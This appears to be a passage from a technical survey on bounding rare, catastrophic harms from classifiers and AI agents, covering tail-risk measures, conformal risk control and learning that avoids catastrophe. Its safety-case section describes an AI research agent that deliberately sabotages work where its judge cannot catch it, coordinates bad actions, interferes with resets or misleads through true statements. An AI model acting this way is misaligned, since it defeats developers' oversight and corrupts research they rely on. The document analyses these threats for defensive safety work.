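A simple way to give a loss L a ceiling is to clip it at some value B, which replaces L with min(L, B). Hoeffding's inequality and other results for bounded losses then apply, but they bound only the average clipped loss. In the triage example, clipping at 100 units lowers the average loss per case from 11.89 units to 1.99, and the 9.9 units it removes come from the patients who would die.

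The full loss is the clipped loss plus the excess over B, so

E[L] = E[min(L, B)] + E[max(L − B, 0)].

Data alone can limit the first term, and they can also limit how often losses exceed B, since that is an ordinary error rate. They cannot limit by how much. For this, a moment assumption is enough. Since (L − 2B)² is never negative, L − B is at most L²/(4B), and therefore

E[max(L − B, 0)] ≤ E[L²]/(4B).

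For the triage costs, this bound is about 5.0 units at B = 5,000, where the true remainder is also 5.0. It is looser at other levels. At B = 100 the bound is about 250 units and the true remainder is 9.9, and at B = 20,000 the bound is 1.25 units and the true remainder is zero. For other powers p above 1, Markov's inequality limits the remainder to m/((p − 1)B^(p−1)).

We can say more if we assume a shape for the tail. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and tail index a, clipping them at B removes a fraction B^(1−a)/a of the average loss. Clipping at 10,000 removes 0.7% of the average if a is 1.5, but 20% if a is 1.16.

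Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues build their PAC-Bayes bound in this way. With one choice of its constants, it reads

expected loss ≤ 1.39 × measured clipped loss + 2B × (KL + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ))/n + remainder.

A higher B increases the middle term and reduces the remainder. Setting B to (mn)^(1/p) gives the best rate. This is also the largest loss that could occur in one of every n cases without violating the moment assumption. The clipping level therefore has to rise with the amount of data. With the triage example's second moment, it is about 5,500 units for 300 cases and 55,000 for 30,000. A developer who keeps B fixed and leaves out the remainder gets a tighter bound with every new case, but that bound doesn't cover harm above B.

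### Can anyone know the moment of a real hazard?

The limit m has to come from outside the test. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, ask whether weaker knowledge could replace it. They study learners that repeatedly choose among options with random rewards, where rare large rewards pose the same problem as rare large harms. A sample of about 1/p cases may easily miss an event of small probability p. Their condition requires that such an event contribute no more to the mean than a fixed multiple of the standard error that the other cases would show at that sample size.

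The triage costs meet this condition only with a large multiple. A sample of 1,000 patients with none from the rarest group would have an average cost of about 1.9 units, with a standard error of 0.3. The true average is 11.89, about 34 standard errors away. Do and Nguyen prove that a learner given the multiple can match, up to constants, the performance of one given the moment. They also prove that no learner can achieve this kind of guarantee for all such distributions without the multiple. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) reports a related limit: when the order of the moment and its size are both unknown, no single method is best at every order.

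One reply is that real harms have physical ceilings. An error about one patient can kill at most one patient, and a fault in a town's water supply can't poison more people than drink from it. If the loss L is the number of people one error harms, and that number is at most B, then E[L^p] is at most B^p, so every moment of L has a known limit.

The arithmetic supports treating a quantity with a remote ceiling, such as the number of victims of a catastrophe, as if it had none, though Taleb objects when analysts do this. How quickly large harms become rare matters far more than the ceiling. Suppose one error could harm up to a million people, and a tester wants to show that expected harm is at most 0.1 people per case. If the tester knows only the ceiling, this takes about 30 million cases without an error, or 30 billion if the ceiling is a billion people. A tester who knew that the harm from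 an error follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5 would need about 81,000 cases, even with no ceiling.

We can learn about the tail from records of past harm. The harm an error would cause in a given case doesn't depend on the classifier, so a hospital can use decades of files, not just the few hundred cases in its test, to learn what delayed treatment does to patients. But the two-worlds argument applies to these records too, because a harm larger than any on file may not have happened yet. Taleb adds that disasters have no typical size under a power law. With a tail index of 1.5, the harms that exceed the largest one on record average three times its size. For a new technology, there may be no records at all.

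A physical ceiling on harm therefore gives a useful bound when it is close to the ordinary harm, as when an error can affect only a single patient. When the ceiling is the population of a city, the bound is finite but seldom useful. Developers can sometimes lower the ceiling. For example, a bank can let its fraud classifier approve only payments of up to $10,000 and send larger ones to its staff. The bank can then lose at most $10,000 on any payment the classifier approves, so clipping the loss at that amount leaves no remainder to estimate for those payments.

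## Can a guarantee cover the worst outcomes and not just the average?

An average harm of 0.119 units per patient can come from slight harm to many patients, or from an error that causes 10,000 units of harm to one patient in every 84,000. A bound on expected harm permits both. Someone who cares about the difference needs a bound on the worst part of the harm distribution, and finance has two standard measures of it.

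Value at risk at tail fraction q is the smallest loss that at most a fraction q of cases exceed. CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction q. We earlier applied CVaR to C, the harm an error would do in each case. Here we apply it to L, the harm the classifier actually does, which is C when it errs and 0 when it is right. If the triage classifier errs on 1% of patients regardless of C, the two measures have the following values.

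| Tail fraction q | Value at risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 11.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 110 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1,090 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 10,000 |

Bounding value at risk also means bounding an error rate, with "error" redefined as a loss above v, because value at risk is at most v exactly when P(L > v) is at most q. The ordinary error bound is the case v = 0. If an error in the rarest group did 10 million units of harm instead of 10,000, then at q = 0.1% value at risk would still be 1, while CVaR would rise from 110 to about 100,000.

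CVaR gives information beyond expected harm only if q is below the error rate. Otherwise, all the errors fall within the worst fraction q, and CVaR is the expected harm divided by q, as in the table's first row (0.119/0.01 = 11.9).

### Why bank regulators changed their measure

Banks must hold capital to absorb trading losses, and for years international rules based the amount on value at risk at q = 1%. In *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the Basel Committee of bank supervisors said it was giving up this measure because the required capital had proved insufficient in the financial crisis. The committee also said that value at risk could not capture "tail risk", the size of the losses beyond the threshold, and had given banks an incentive to take on such risk.

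A simple example of the incentive is a trade that earns 1 unit in 99.5% of periods and loses 1,000 units in the rest. Its value at risk at q = 1% is a gain of 1 unit, because the large loss occurs in less than 1% of periods. Its CVaR at q = 2.5% is a loss of about 199 units.

The Basel Committee chose CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall, at q = 2.5%. It expected this to give broadly the same level of protection as value at risk at 1%. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. For a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5, expected shortfall is about 63% larger, so the change matters most where tails are heavy. The Committee adopted the change in January 2016 and kept expected shortfall for banks that use their own models in its final 2019 standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*.

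### Turning the tail into an average

CVaR looks awkward to work with, because one has to find the worst cases before averaging them, and changing the classifier changes which cases are worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), showed how to find the threshold and minimize CVaR at the same time. Their formula is

CVaR_q(L) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/q.

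This works because raising t by a small amount h increases the first term by h and reduces the second by about h × P(L > t)/q. The sum therefore falls as long as P(L > t) is above q, and it stops falling when t reaches the value at risk. At that point the sum is the value at risk plus the average excess over it within the worst fraction q, and that total is CVaR. For the triage classifier at q = 0.1%, the sum is 118.9 at t = 0, 109.9 at t = 1 and 199 at t = 100.

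For any fixed t, the expression is an ordinary average of a transformed loss,

u = t + max(L − t, 0)/q.

A developer can adjust the classifier and t together to minimize the sample average of u, using the same methods as for average loss. A tester can choose t from separate data and then apply any bound for averages to u. A badly chosen t makes the bound looser but still valid, because the expected value of u is never below CVaR for any t.

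Dividing by q increases the number of cases needed. If no loss exceeds B, the transformed loss can still be as large as B/q. Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of cases proportional to the square of the range, so at q = 0.1% it would take up to a million times as many cases as for the average loss at the same precision. Variance-based bounds reduce this factor to about a thousand, because the largest values of u occur in only a fraction q of cases.

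### Bounds for learned classifiers

The CVaR of a test sample is easy to compute but can be far too low. In a sample of 10,000 patients, the triage classifier has a 90% chance of making no error in the rarest group. If the sample contains one error that causes 100 units of harm and the rest are minor, the sample's CVaR at q = 0.1% is about 11, a tenth of the true value.

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, bound the gap for losses between 0 and 1. Like other PAC-Bayes bounds, theirs applies to a randomized classifier. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

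true CVaR ≤ Ĉ + √(5.4 × Ĉ × K/(qn)) + 2eĈ + 5.4 × K/(qn).

Ĉ is the sample CVaR, and K is the relative entropy (KL) plus ln(N/δ), where N is log₂(n/q) rounded up. The small correction e is √(ln(N/δ)/(2qn)) + ln(N/δ)/(3qn). The sample size n appears almost only in the product qn, which is the number of cases in the tail.

The proof uses the fact that CVaR equals the largest average loss that can be reached by reweighting the cases, when no case may count for more than 1/q times its normal weight. If we choose the weights that reach this maximum for the true distribution and multiply each loss by its weight, the true average of the weighted losses is exactly the CVaR. In the sample, these weights average close to 1, so the sample average of the weighted losses can be only slightly above Ĉ. Standard tools can then bound the gap between the sample average and the true average.

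Suppose q = 1%, Ĉ = 0.1 and the developer fixed the classifier in advance, so that the relative entropy is zero. At 95% confidence the bound is 0.21 with 100,000 cases and 0.13 with a million. All the added terms except the last shrink along with Ĉ. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that this is not true of bounds from older techniques. Even so, certifying that the triage classifier's CVaR at q = 0.1% is at most 110 units would take about 3.5 million cases, none showing any harm. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the bound for a test without errors gives the same guarantee with about 270,000 cases.

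Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, extend such bounds to a single deployed model drawn from the learned distribution. They also bound the loss on the worst mixture of subgroups of the data in which no subgroup's weight rises by more than a factor of 1/q. This protects a small group with a high average loss, but not a few badly harmed people within a group whose average loss is low.

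These results assume losses between 0 and 1. For heavy tails, Mulumudi and colleagues study a developer who picks the model with the lowest sample CVaR from a set of candidates. If E[L^(1+λ)] is at most m for every candidate, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen model's true CVaR exceeds the best candidate's by at most

(constant/q) × m^(1/(1+λ)) × ((d ln n + ln(1/δ))/n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

where d measures how varied the candidates are. This is the heavy-tail rate from the previous section, multiplied by 1/q. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on q and, up to logarithmic factors, on n, so no cleverer method of choosing can avoid the extra factor. Cutting q tenfold at the same precision takes about 100 times as much data if λ = 1 and 1,000 times as much if λ = 0.5. With losses between 0 and 1 it takes about ten times as much.

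Heavy tails can also make the choice of model fragile. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case with two models, one of which truly has the lower CVaR, in which adding or removing a single observation can reverse the developer's choice. The probability of drawing such a sample is small, but it falls only about as fast as n^(−λ), where n is the sample size. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as much data reduces it roughly tenfold. The example is artificial, and the proof doesn't establish how often real comparisons are this fragile, but it is still a reason to check whether a ranking by CVaR changes when the largest loss is removed.

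### Conformal risk control

The bounds so far judge a classifier and leave it as it is. Another family of methods adjusts a finished classifier until it meets a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, do this for expected loss. Their method needs a setting s that makes the system more conservative as it rises. In triage, a higher s could mean flagging patients at a lower danger score. The loss on each case must never increase as s rises, and it must have a known maximum B. The steps for a target level τ are:

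1. Set aside n calibration cases with known answers, which played no part in training.
2. For each setting s, add up the losses that the system would cause on these cases.
3. Add B, as if one more case had the largest possible loss, and divide the total by n + 1.
4. Use the smallest s for which the result is at most τ. If no setting passes, use the most conservative one.

The expected loss on the new case is then at most τ, provided the most conservative setting always meets the target and the cases are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to come in any order, as with independent draws from one distribution.

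The proof compares the chosen setting with an ideal one, the smallest s that would pass if the new case's real loss replaced B. Since the real loss is at most B, the ideal setting is no more conservative than the chosen one, so the loss at the chosen setting is no greater. The ideal setting depends on all n + 1 cases but not on their order. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at the ideal setting is their average loss, which is at most τ.

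The method doesn't require knowing the distribution, and it is only slightly conservative. For continuously distributed losses, the expected loss is at least τ − 2B/(n + 1). But step 3 requires B/(n + 1) to be at most τ even if no calibration case shows a loss, so a limit of 0.119 units in the triage example requires about 84,000 calibration cases. The earlier figure of 250,000 was for 95% confidence, whereas this guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, and an unlucky sample can lead to a setting that misses the target.

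In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images to set a 10% limit on the share of tumor pixels that a model missed in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, the model missed more than 10% in about 45% of the splits, although some of that variation comes from the test images. Another test used a graded loss like those in the studies of photograph classification, and the model could name a broader category when unsure. The target for the average tree distance was 5% of the tree's depth, and the result was 4.99%.

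Angelopoulos and colleagues also control value at risk, by replacing the loss with one that equals 1 when the original loss exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise. They leave conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, as an open problem.

### Conformal control of the tail

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) solved it in *Conformal Risk Training* with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed t, the transformed loss u still never increases as the setting becomes more conservative, so the same four steps work with u in place of L and the largest possible u in place of B. The steps keep the expected value of u at or below τ, and CVaR can't exceed that expected value. The developer has to choose t without looking at the calibration cases.

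The imaginary extra case carries more weight when the guarantee covers the tail instead of the average. To keep the triage classifier's CVaR at q = 0.1% to at most 110 units, a hospital needs about 91,000 calibration cases, even if none of them has a loss. With fewer cases, it must use the most conservative setting.

Adjusting a model after training to meet a strict error limit can make it nearly useless. When Yeh and colleagues limited missed tumor pixels to 1% this way, the model wrongly marked 80% of healthy pixels. They therefore made the adjustment part of training. They split each batch of training data in two, use one half to choose the setting and the other to measure performance at that setting, and the model learns from the result. They then choose the final setting with fresh calibration data. For targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, this lowered the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on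 average while still controlling the expected miss rate.

They tested CVaR itself on a battery that buys and sells electricity according to predicted prices. The setting is the size of the trades, and a size of zero is safe. Larger trades increase the loss on some days and the gain on others. This is not a problem for CVaR if t is at least the largest loss possible at the safest setting. On days when larger trades help, the loss then never rises above t, and u stays constant.

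The measured CVaR stayed within its target at tail fractions of 10%, 5% and 1%. Including the adjustment in training, rather than applying it to a finished model, raised average performance, mostly profit, by 7.2% to 22.6%. But in a sensitivity test with the CVaR target held at 10, protecting against rarer losses lowered the average performance score, from 35.6 at a tail fraction of 10% to 9.0 at 1%.

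The battery's guarantee requires a maximum loss, which Yeh and colleagues set at 100 because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded it. Here too, the true maximum is unknown, so a price spike worse than any in those data could break the guarantee.

### When the data keep changing

Electricity prices and the behavior of users drift, so old cases may not be exchangeable with new ones. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop this assumption and adjust the setting after every case. If the transformed loss u is above the target, the system becomes more cautious in proportion to the excess, and if u is below, it relaxes. A second update learns the threshold t as the losses come in. After T cases, the CVaR of the losses that actually occurred is at most

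τ + constant/√T.

This holds for any sequence of losses between known limits, even one that an adversary chooses. But the control is asymptotic, and the constant in the bound grows quickly as q shrinks. For losses between 0 and 1, the proof's constants guarantee an excess over the target below 0.1 only after roughly 25,000 cases at q = 15%, and after about 660 million at q = 1%.

The method settled much faster in experiments. In one, it filtered a small language model's answers by toxicity score, with a CVaR target of 0.1 at q = 15%, and stayed close to the target even as the researchers made toxic answers more common. A fixed filter based on the first 1,000 samples was much stricter than necessary. In another, the method divided money between US stocks and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. CVaR over 180-day windows stayed near the target and rose modestly in crises such as 2008. But at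 q = 15%, the tail of a 180-day window contains 27 days, so these tests show little about whether the method can control losses that occur once in a thousand days. The method also can adjust to a new danger only after that danger has caused harm.

### Harms that the guarantees miss

Calibration data may lack a kind of outcome that occurs in use. Suppose 0.1% of a hospital's future patients have a new disease that no calibration patient had, and that an error about any of them causes 10,000 units of harm. These errors can raise the expected harm per patient by as much as 10 units. At q = 0.1%, they can make up all of the worst outcomes that CVaR averages, so CVaR can reach 10,000 whatever the target was. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a known change in the mix of cases by reweighting the calibration losses, but reweighting can't correct for a kind of case that the calibration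 data lack.

Bank supervisors met this problem before the financial crisis. The prices of some complex credit products had hardly moved, so models based on past prices understated the risk. In its 2013 review, the Basel Committee decided to explore an extra check on whether the capital required for trading desks that deal in such products is too small for the size of the desk. It also proposed that banks compute expected shortfall for the worst twelve months in a record going back at least to 2005. The calculation would then include known crises, but not a new kind of crisis.

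Greater caution can also increase the loss. If a triage classifier flags so many patients that the doctors fall behind, urgent patients wait longer. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method's expected loss can then be close to its upper bound B, whatever the target. One remedy is to replace each case's loss at a setting with its worst loss at that setting or any more conservative one. This restores the guarantee but may require far too much caution. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with a milder version that corrects only the average loss curve and whose known guarantee is asymptotic.

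*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning how much the expected loss changes when one case is left out of the calibration data. With 10,000 independent calibration cases and a grid of 101 settings, one of them perfectly safe, the paper's general bound allows the expected loss to exceed the target by about 2.5% of the maximum loss. That excess may be acceptable for missed tumor pixels, but in the triage example it is 250 units per patient, more than 20 times the average harm if the classifier were wrong about every patient.

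CVaR is an average, so it can hide differences within the tail. A CVaR of 110 units at q = 0.1% could mean that each of the worst 100 cases in 100,000 causes 110 units of harm. In the triage example, one of those 100 causes 10,000 units, nine cause 100 and the other 90 cause 1. A bound on CVaR still limits how often extreme losses occur, because for any x above the CVaR, losses of at least x occur in at most a fraction q × CVaR/x of cases. Here that allows 10,000-unit losses in about 1.1 cases per 100,000, and the classifier causes them in one. A smaller q would separate the fatal errors from the minor ones but leave fewer cases from which to estimate the tail.

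## When is a low error rate enough, and what if one error cannot be undone?

A bound on expected harm or on CVaR concerns the harm from a single decision, but a classifier may make thousands or millions of decisions. If a certain kind of error causes irreversible harm, the concern is whether that error ever happens, which depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate.

### Small chances over many decisions

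Suppose each decision causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that T decisions cause at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^T, or about 1 − e^(−pT) when p is small.

If p is one in a million, this chance is about 10% over 100,000 decisions, 63% over a million and 99.995% over ten million. To keep it at 1% over a million decisions, p has to be about one in 100 million.

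Tests can rarely show that p is so low. By the bound for a test without errors, showing at 95% confidence that p is at most one in 100 million takes about 300 million test decisions without a catastrophe, which is 300 times as many decisions as the system will make in use. A test of only a million decisions without a catastrophe shows at the same confidence that the chance of no catastrophe in the next million, (1 − p)^1,000,000, is at least 0.05, so the chance of a catastrophe is at most 95%. Any such test also has to take place in a simulation or another setting where failures do no real damage.

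If each of T decisions has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is pT even when the decisions aren't independent. The chance of at least one is never more than pT and can be much lower. For example, if failures always come in batches of 100 because many copies of a program share a flaw, a million decisions with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each have only about a 1% chance of causing any catastrophes, but would cause 100 if they did.

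### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described conditions under which average performance is enough. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do much harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use his definition, which has two main quantities:

- ρ is the most that one decision can change the total expected value, if the system behaves as its developers intend from then on.
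- k is the retraining delay, the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results of an earlier one.

The goal is that, over T decisions, the system's total value falls short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T. An aligned system does what its developers intend.

If ρ = 1 unit, k = 100 and the constant is 1, the shortfall over a million decisions is at most 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most a million units, or 0.01 per decision. The bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. If one decision can destroy everything, ρ is as large as that total, and the bound does not rule out losing all of it.

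We can see why average performance is enough in this setting by imagining an aligned system that makes all T decisions, then handing them over to the real system one at a time, starting with the first. Each handover changes the expected total by the difference between the two systems' choices at that step, with aligned behavior afterward. These T differences add up to the total shortfall, which is called regret in the theory of online learning, where a system learns while it is in use. Regret is how much worse a learner does in total than a reference policy. For some kinds of learning problem, standard training methods keep it to the order of √T.

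An advantage of this approach over the error bounds discussed so far is that it does not require test cases from the distribution the system will face. If the inputs change in a low-stakes setting, the system may do badly for a while, but each block of k decisions can cause a loss of at most ρk, and developers can retrain the system on the new inputs before the losses become large.

The √T guarantee has been proven only for convex losses, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is better only than nearby ones. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano expects them to behave similarly but can't prove it. The developers also need correct feedback on the new inputs, although the consequences of a decision may take years to appear. And the system must not be able to seize resources or corrupt its own training before they can retrain it. Christiano does not expect all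 real settings to meet these conditions, and he proposed the low-stakes setting as an easier problem to solve first.

He also warns that low stakes for each decision don't rule out disaster. In his example, a society has so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, they may approve every piece and still end up with a terrible outcome. Retraining doesn't help here, because the feedback is wrong in the same direction each time.

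### From an error rate to an unacceptable outcome

Buhl and colleagues, mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, apply the low-stakes idea to an AI agent that does AI research. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The agent runs in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, before sending back a paper. The developers then reset the data center. Of the possible dangers, they analyze sabotage in most detail, such as a paper based on faked data.

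The agent learns through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a model of a human judge picks the winner, and the winner gets a reward. If honesty is the winning strategy, this can train a system to be honest even on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays it well errs in at most a small fraction of cases.
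3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate at or below ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Only the fourth claim is about harm. Because nobody can tell which errors the judge will miss, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as a capable adversary could make it. They then argue that successful sabotage requires at least Z bad actions, more than the agent can take in one run. Experts have to determine Z by working out how an attack could succeed. The developers can raise Z by having a separately trained version of the model debate the finished paper several times and using the paper only if it passes every time.

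Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and the error rate ε is 0.001, so the agent takes one bad action per run on average. The chance of Z or more bad actions in a run depends on whether the errors are independent. If they may be coordinated, only Markov's inequality applies, so the chance is at most the average number of bad actions divided by Z.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance per run if errors are independent | Upper bound if errors may be coordinated |
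|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

At Z = 5, an agent that takes five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others reaches the 20% bound, though its error rate is still 0.1%. To lower the bound for coordinated errors to 0.4%, the developers would need an error rate of 0.002%, a fiftieth of the original.

The main failure that Buhl and colleagues consider is an agent that deliberately errs where the judge can't catch it. Such errors could form a coordinated plan, so the relevant figure is 20%. The second column would suit an agent that makes honest mistakes. The 20% figure would not apply if the developers could show that the error rate stays below ε in every run, not just on average. The agent could then take at most one bad action per run, so sabotage that needs five would be impossible. Buhl and colleagues state their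 claims as simply true or false, but they say a real safety case should preferably state them as probabilities.

Even at 0.4% per run, the chance that at least one of 100 independent runs includes five bad actions is about 31%. The safety case also assumes that errors in different runs can't combine, which is why the developers reset the data center. Buhl and colleagues list several ways this could fail. The agent might interfere with the reset, or copies of it might follow the same plan without communicating, because they are the same system. It might also sabotage research slowly, through statements that are true but misleading. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions than the experts assumed.

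When outcomes are graded instead of simply acceptable or unacceptable, Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of the order of

ρk√T + ρεT,

where ε is the error rate that debate training leaves. The second term charges every remaining error the maximum ρ, just as the earlier bound ε × C_max charges every error the maximum cost. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε = 0.001, it is only 1,000 units after a million decisions, compared with 100,000 for the first term. But it grows in proportion to T, and it catches up after ten billion decisions. From then on, further retraining hardly reduces the average shortfall allowed by the bound, because the judge keeps missing the same share of errors.

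### What fails when stakes are high

If one bad action is enough to cause a catastrophe, Z is 1, and a run of 1,000 actions at an error rate of 0.001 has a 63% chance of going wrong when errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues accept that their fourth claim then fails by definition. The third fails too, because retraining after a catastrophe comes too late. The developers would instead need a guarantee that a system that behaves well in training will behave the same way in use.

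One of their two hopes for such settings is to apply the checking and retraining to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. They think this might rescue the third claim, but it would only partly rescue the fourth.

The other hope is that severe errors are more likely to be caught. A human judge may overlook a slightly misleading sentence but notice a plan to delete the company's records, so the errors that remain could be harmless. In the terms used earlier, the covariance between error and cost would be negative. Buhl and colleagues call this plausible but say they are far from confident in either approach. The effect would have to be strong, because keeping the chance of a severe error to 1% over 1,000 actions requires that at most one in 100 of the remaining errors be severe. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, language models repeated a doctor's potentially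 fatal suggestions less often than mild ones, but only by a factor of about two. An agent that searches for errors its judge will miss may also make the remaining errors more severe, since it has most to gain from the harmful ones.

AI researchers disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI comes from rare misbehavior. In the forum discussion *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current systems do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If that is true now, he is 80% confident that it will remain true up to early superintelligence. Even if it does, he believes the risk of an existential catastrophe would be above 10%, because of what such systems might do on a tiny minority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have badly unintended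 goals, though rare bad goals make such systems more likely. A low error rate on ordinary inputs is poor evidence of safety if RohanS is right, but it is stronger evidence if Cotton-Barratt is right and the system isn't behaving well only because it is being watched.

### Why low regret permits catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts from a weakness in the usual goal of online learning, sublinear regret. Regret is sublinear when its total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so that the average per decision goes to zero. A learner with a regret of √T after T decisions may lose 1,000 units over a million decisions. If a fatal crash counts as one unit of loss, the learner may cause 1,000 fatal crashes and still meet the goal. Most methods with such guarantees learn by trying every kind of action to see what happens,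 which would be unsafe for training a surgical robot.

Plaut and colleagues therefore change the objective. The payoff μ_t of the learner's action at step t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximize the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. The steps don't have to be independent, because each payoff is already conditional on the steps before it. If every payoff is 0.999999, the average over a million steps is nearly perfect, but the product is only 37%.

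The learner can't find out which actions are safe by trying them, so it has a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical program. At any step it may ask the mentor, and it then sees and takes the action the mentor would choose. It never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Regret is now the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

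### When asking for help isn't enough

In general, no learner can avoid catastrophe while only rarely asking its mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the learner asks goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof treats each input as a random number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly dangerous action, and knowing which is which in one section reveals nothing about the others. The danger of the wrong action is zero at a section's edges and highest in the middle.

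Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and that a wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability at most one in 20,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and it is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, with an average probability of one in 40,000, but the learner takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is around e^(−11), or 0.001%.

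The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake in the construction would be so mild that even a learner that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe about 78% of the time.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The impossibility proof relies on mentors whose behavior can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues show that a learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of limited complexity. In one version, the set has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs can't concentrate too heavily in any small region. In the other, an adversary may choose the inputs freely, but the set must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that is told the right answer after every step. This condition is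 demanding, because even the set of simple rules of the form "act if the reading is above some threshold" has an infinite Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and works like this at every step:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action, and lower the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a candidate at random, with chances in proportion to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
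3. Look at the stored inputs for which the mentor chose that same action, and find the one nearest to the current input.
4. If even the nearest is more than a distance r away, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the new example. If not, take the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do. The distance check limits how dangerous each departure can be, thanks to an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor's action for one input is used on another, it is at most L times the distance between the inputs more dangerous than the right action, for some fixed number L. An error on a familiar input therefore adds at most L × r to the chance of catastrophe, and

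total regret ≤ expected number of errors × L × r.

For inputs described by a single number, a million steps with r = 0.0001 lead to around 100 errors, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The total regret is then about 0.01 × L. The algorithm needs to know T in advance to choose r. The total can therefore shrink as T grows, because a learner with more steps ahead is more cautious from the first step.

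This requires a large number of questions, around 100,000 in this example, or one step in ten. With inputs described by D numbers, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2D + 1)) and the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4D + 2)). At D = 10 and a million steps, the same rough calculation gives a regret of 0.52 × L and a question on 72% of steps. Getting that share down to 10% would take 10⁴² steps. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may do better on a particular problem, but they are far too weak to serve as a guarantee for inputs like medical images, which have thousands of pixels.

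The learner's safety also depends on the mentor's, because the result shows only that the learner will be almost as safe as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a 63% chance of causing at least one over a million steps, and a learner with no regret would have the same chance. Plaut and colleagues say that if a use has no mentor who is almost perfectly safe, it may be better not to build the system.

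The local generalization assumption is harder to judge. Without any such assumption, the learner may have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible, even with a simple set of policies and well-spread inputs. The learner doesn't need to know L, but it needs a measure of distance under which nearby inputs are about equally dangerous. If the measure leaves out the feature that makes a case deadly, the learner will treat that case as familiar and won't ask for help.

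### Actions that change the future

In the 2024 model, the learner aims only to avoid catastrophe, and its performance is compared with the mentor's on the same inputs. In practice, a learner's actions also affect which situations it faces next. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to learners that must also earn rewards in a world they can't reset.

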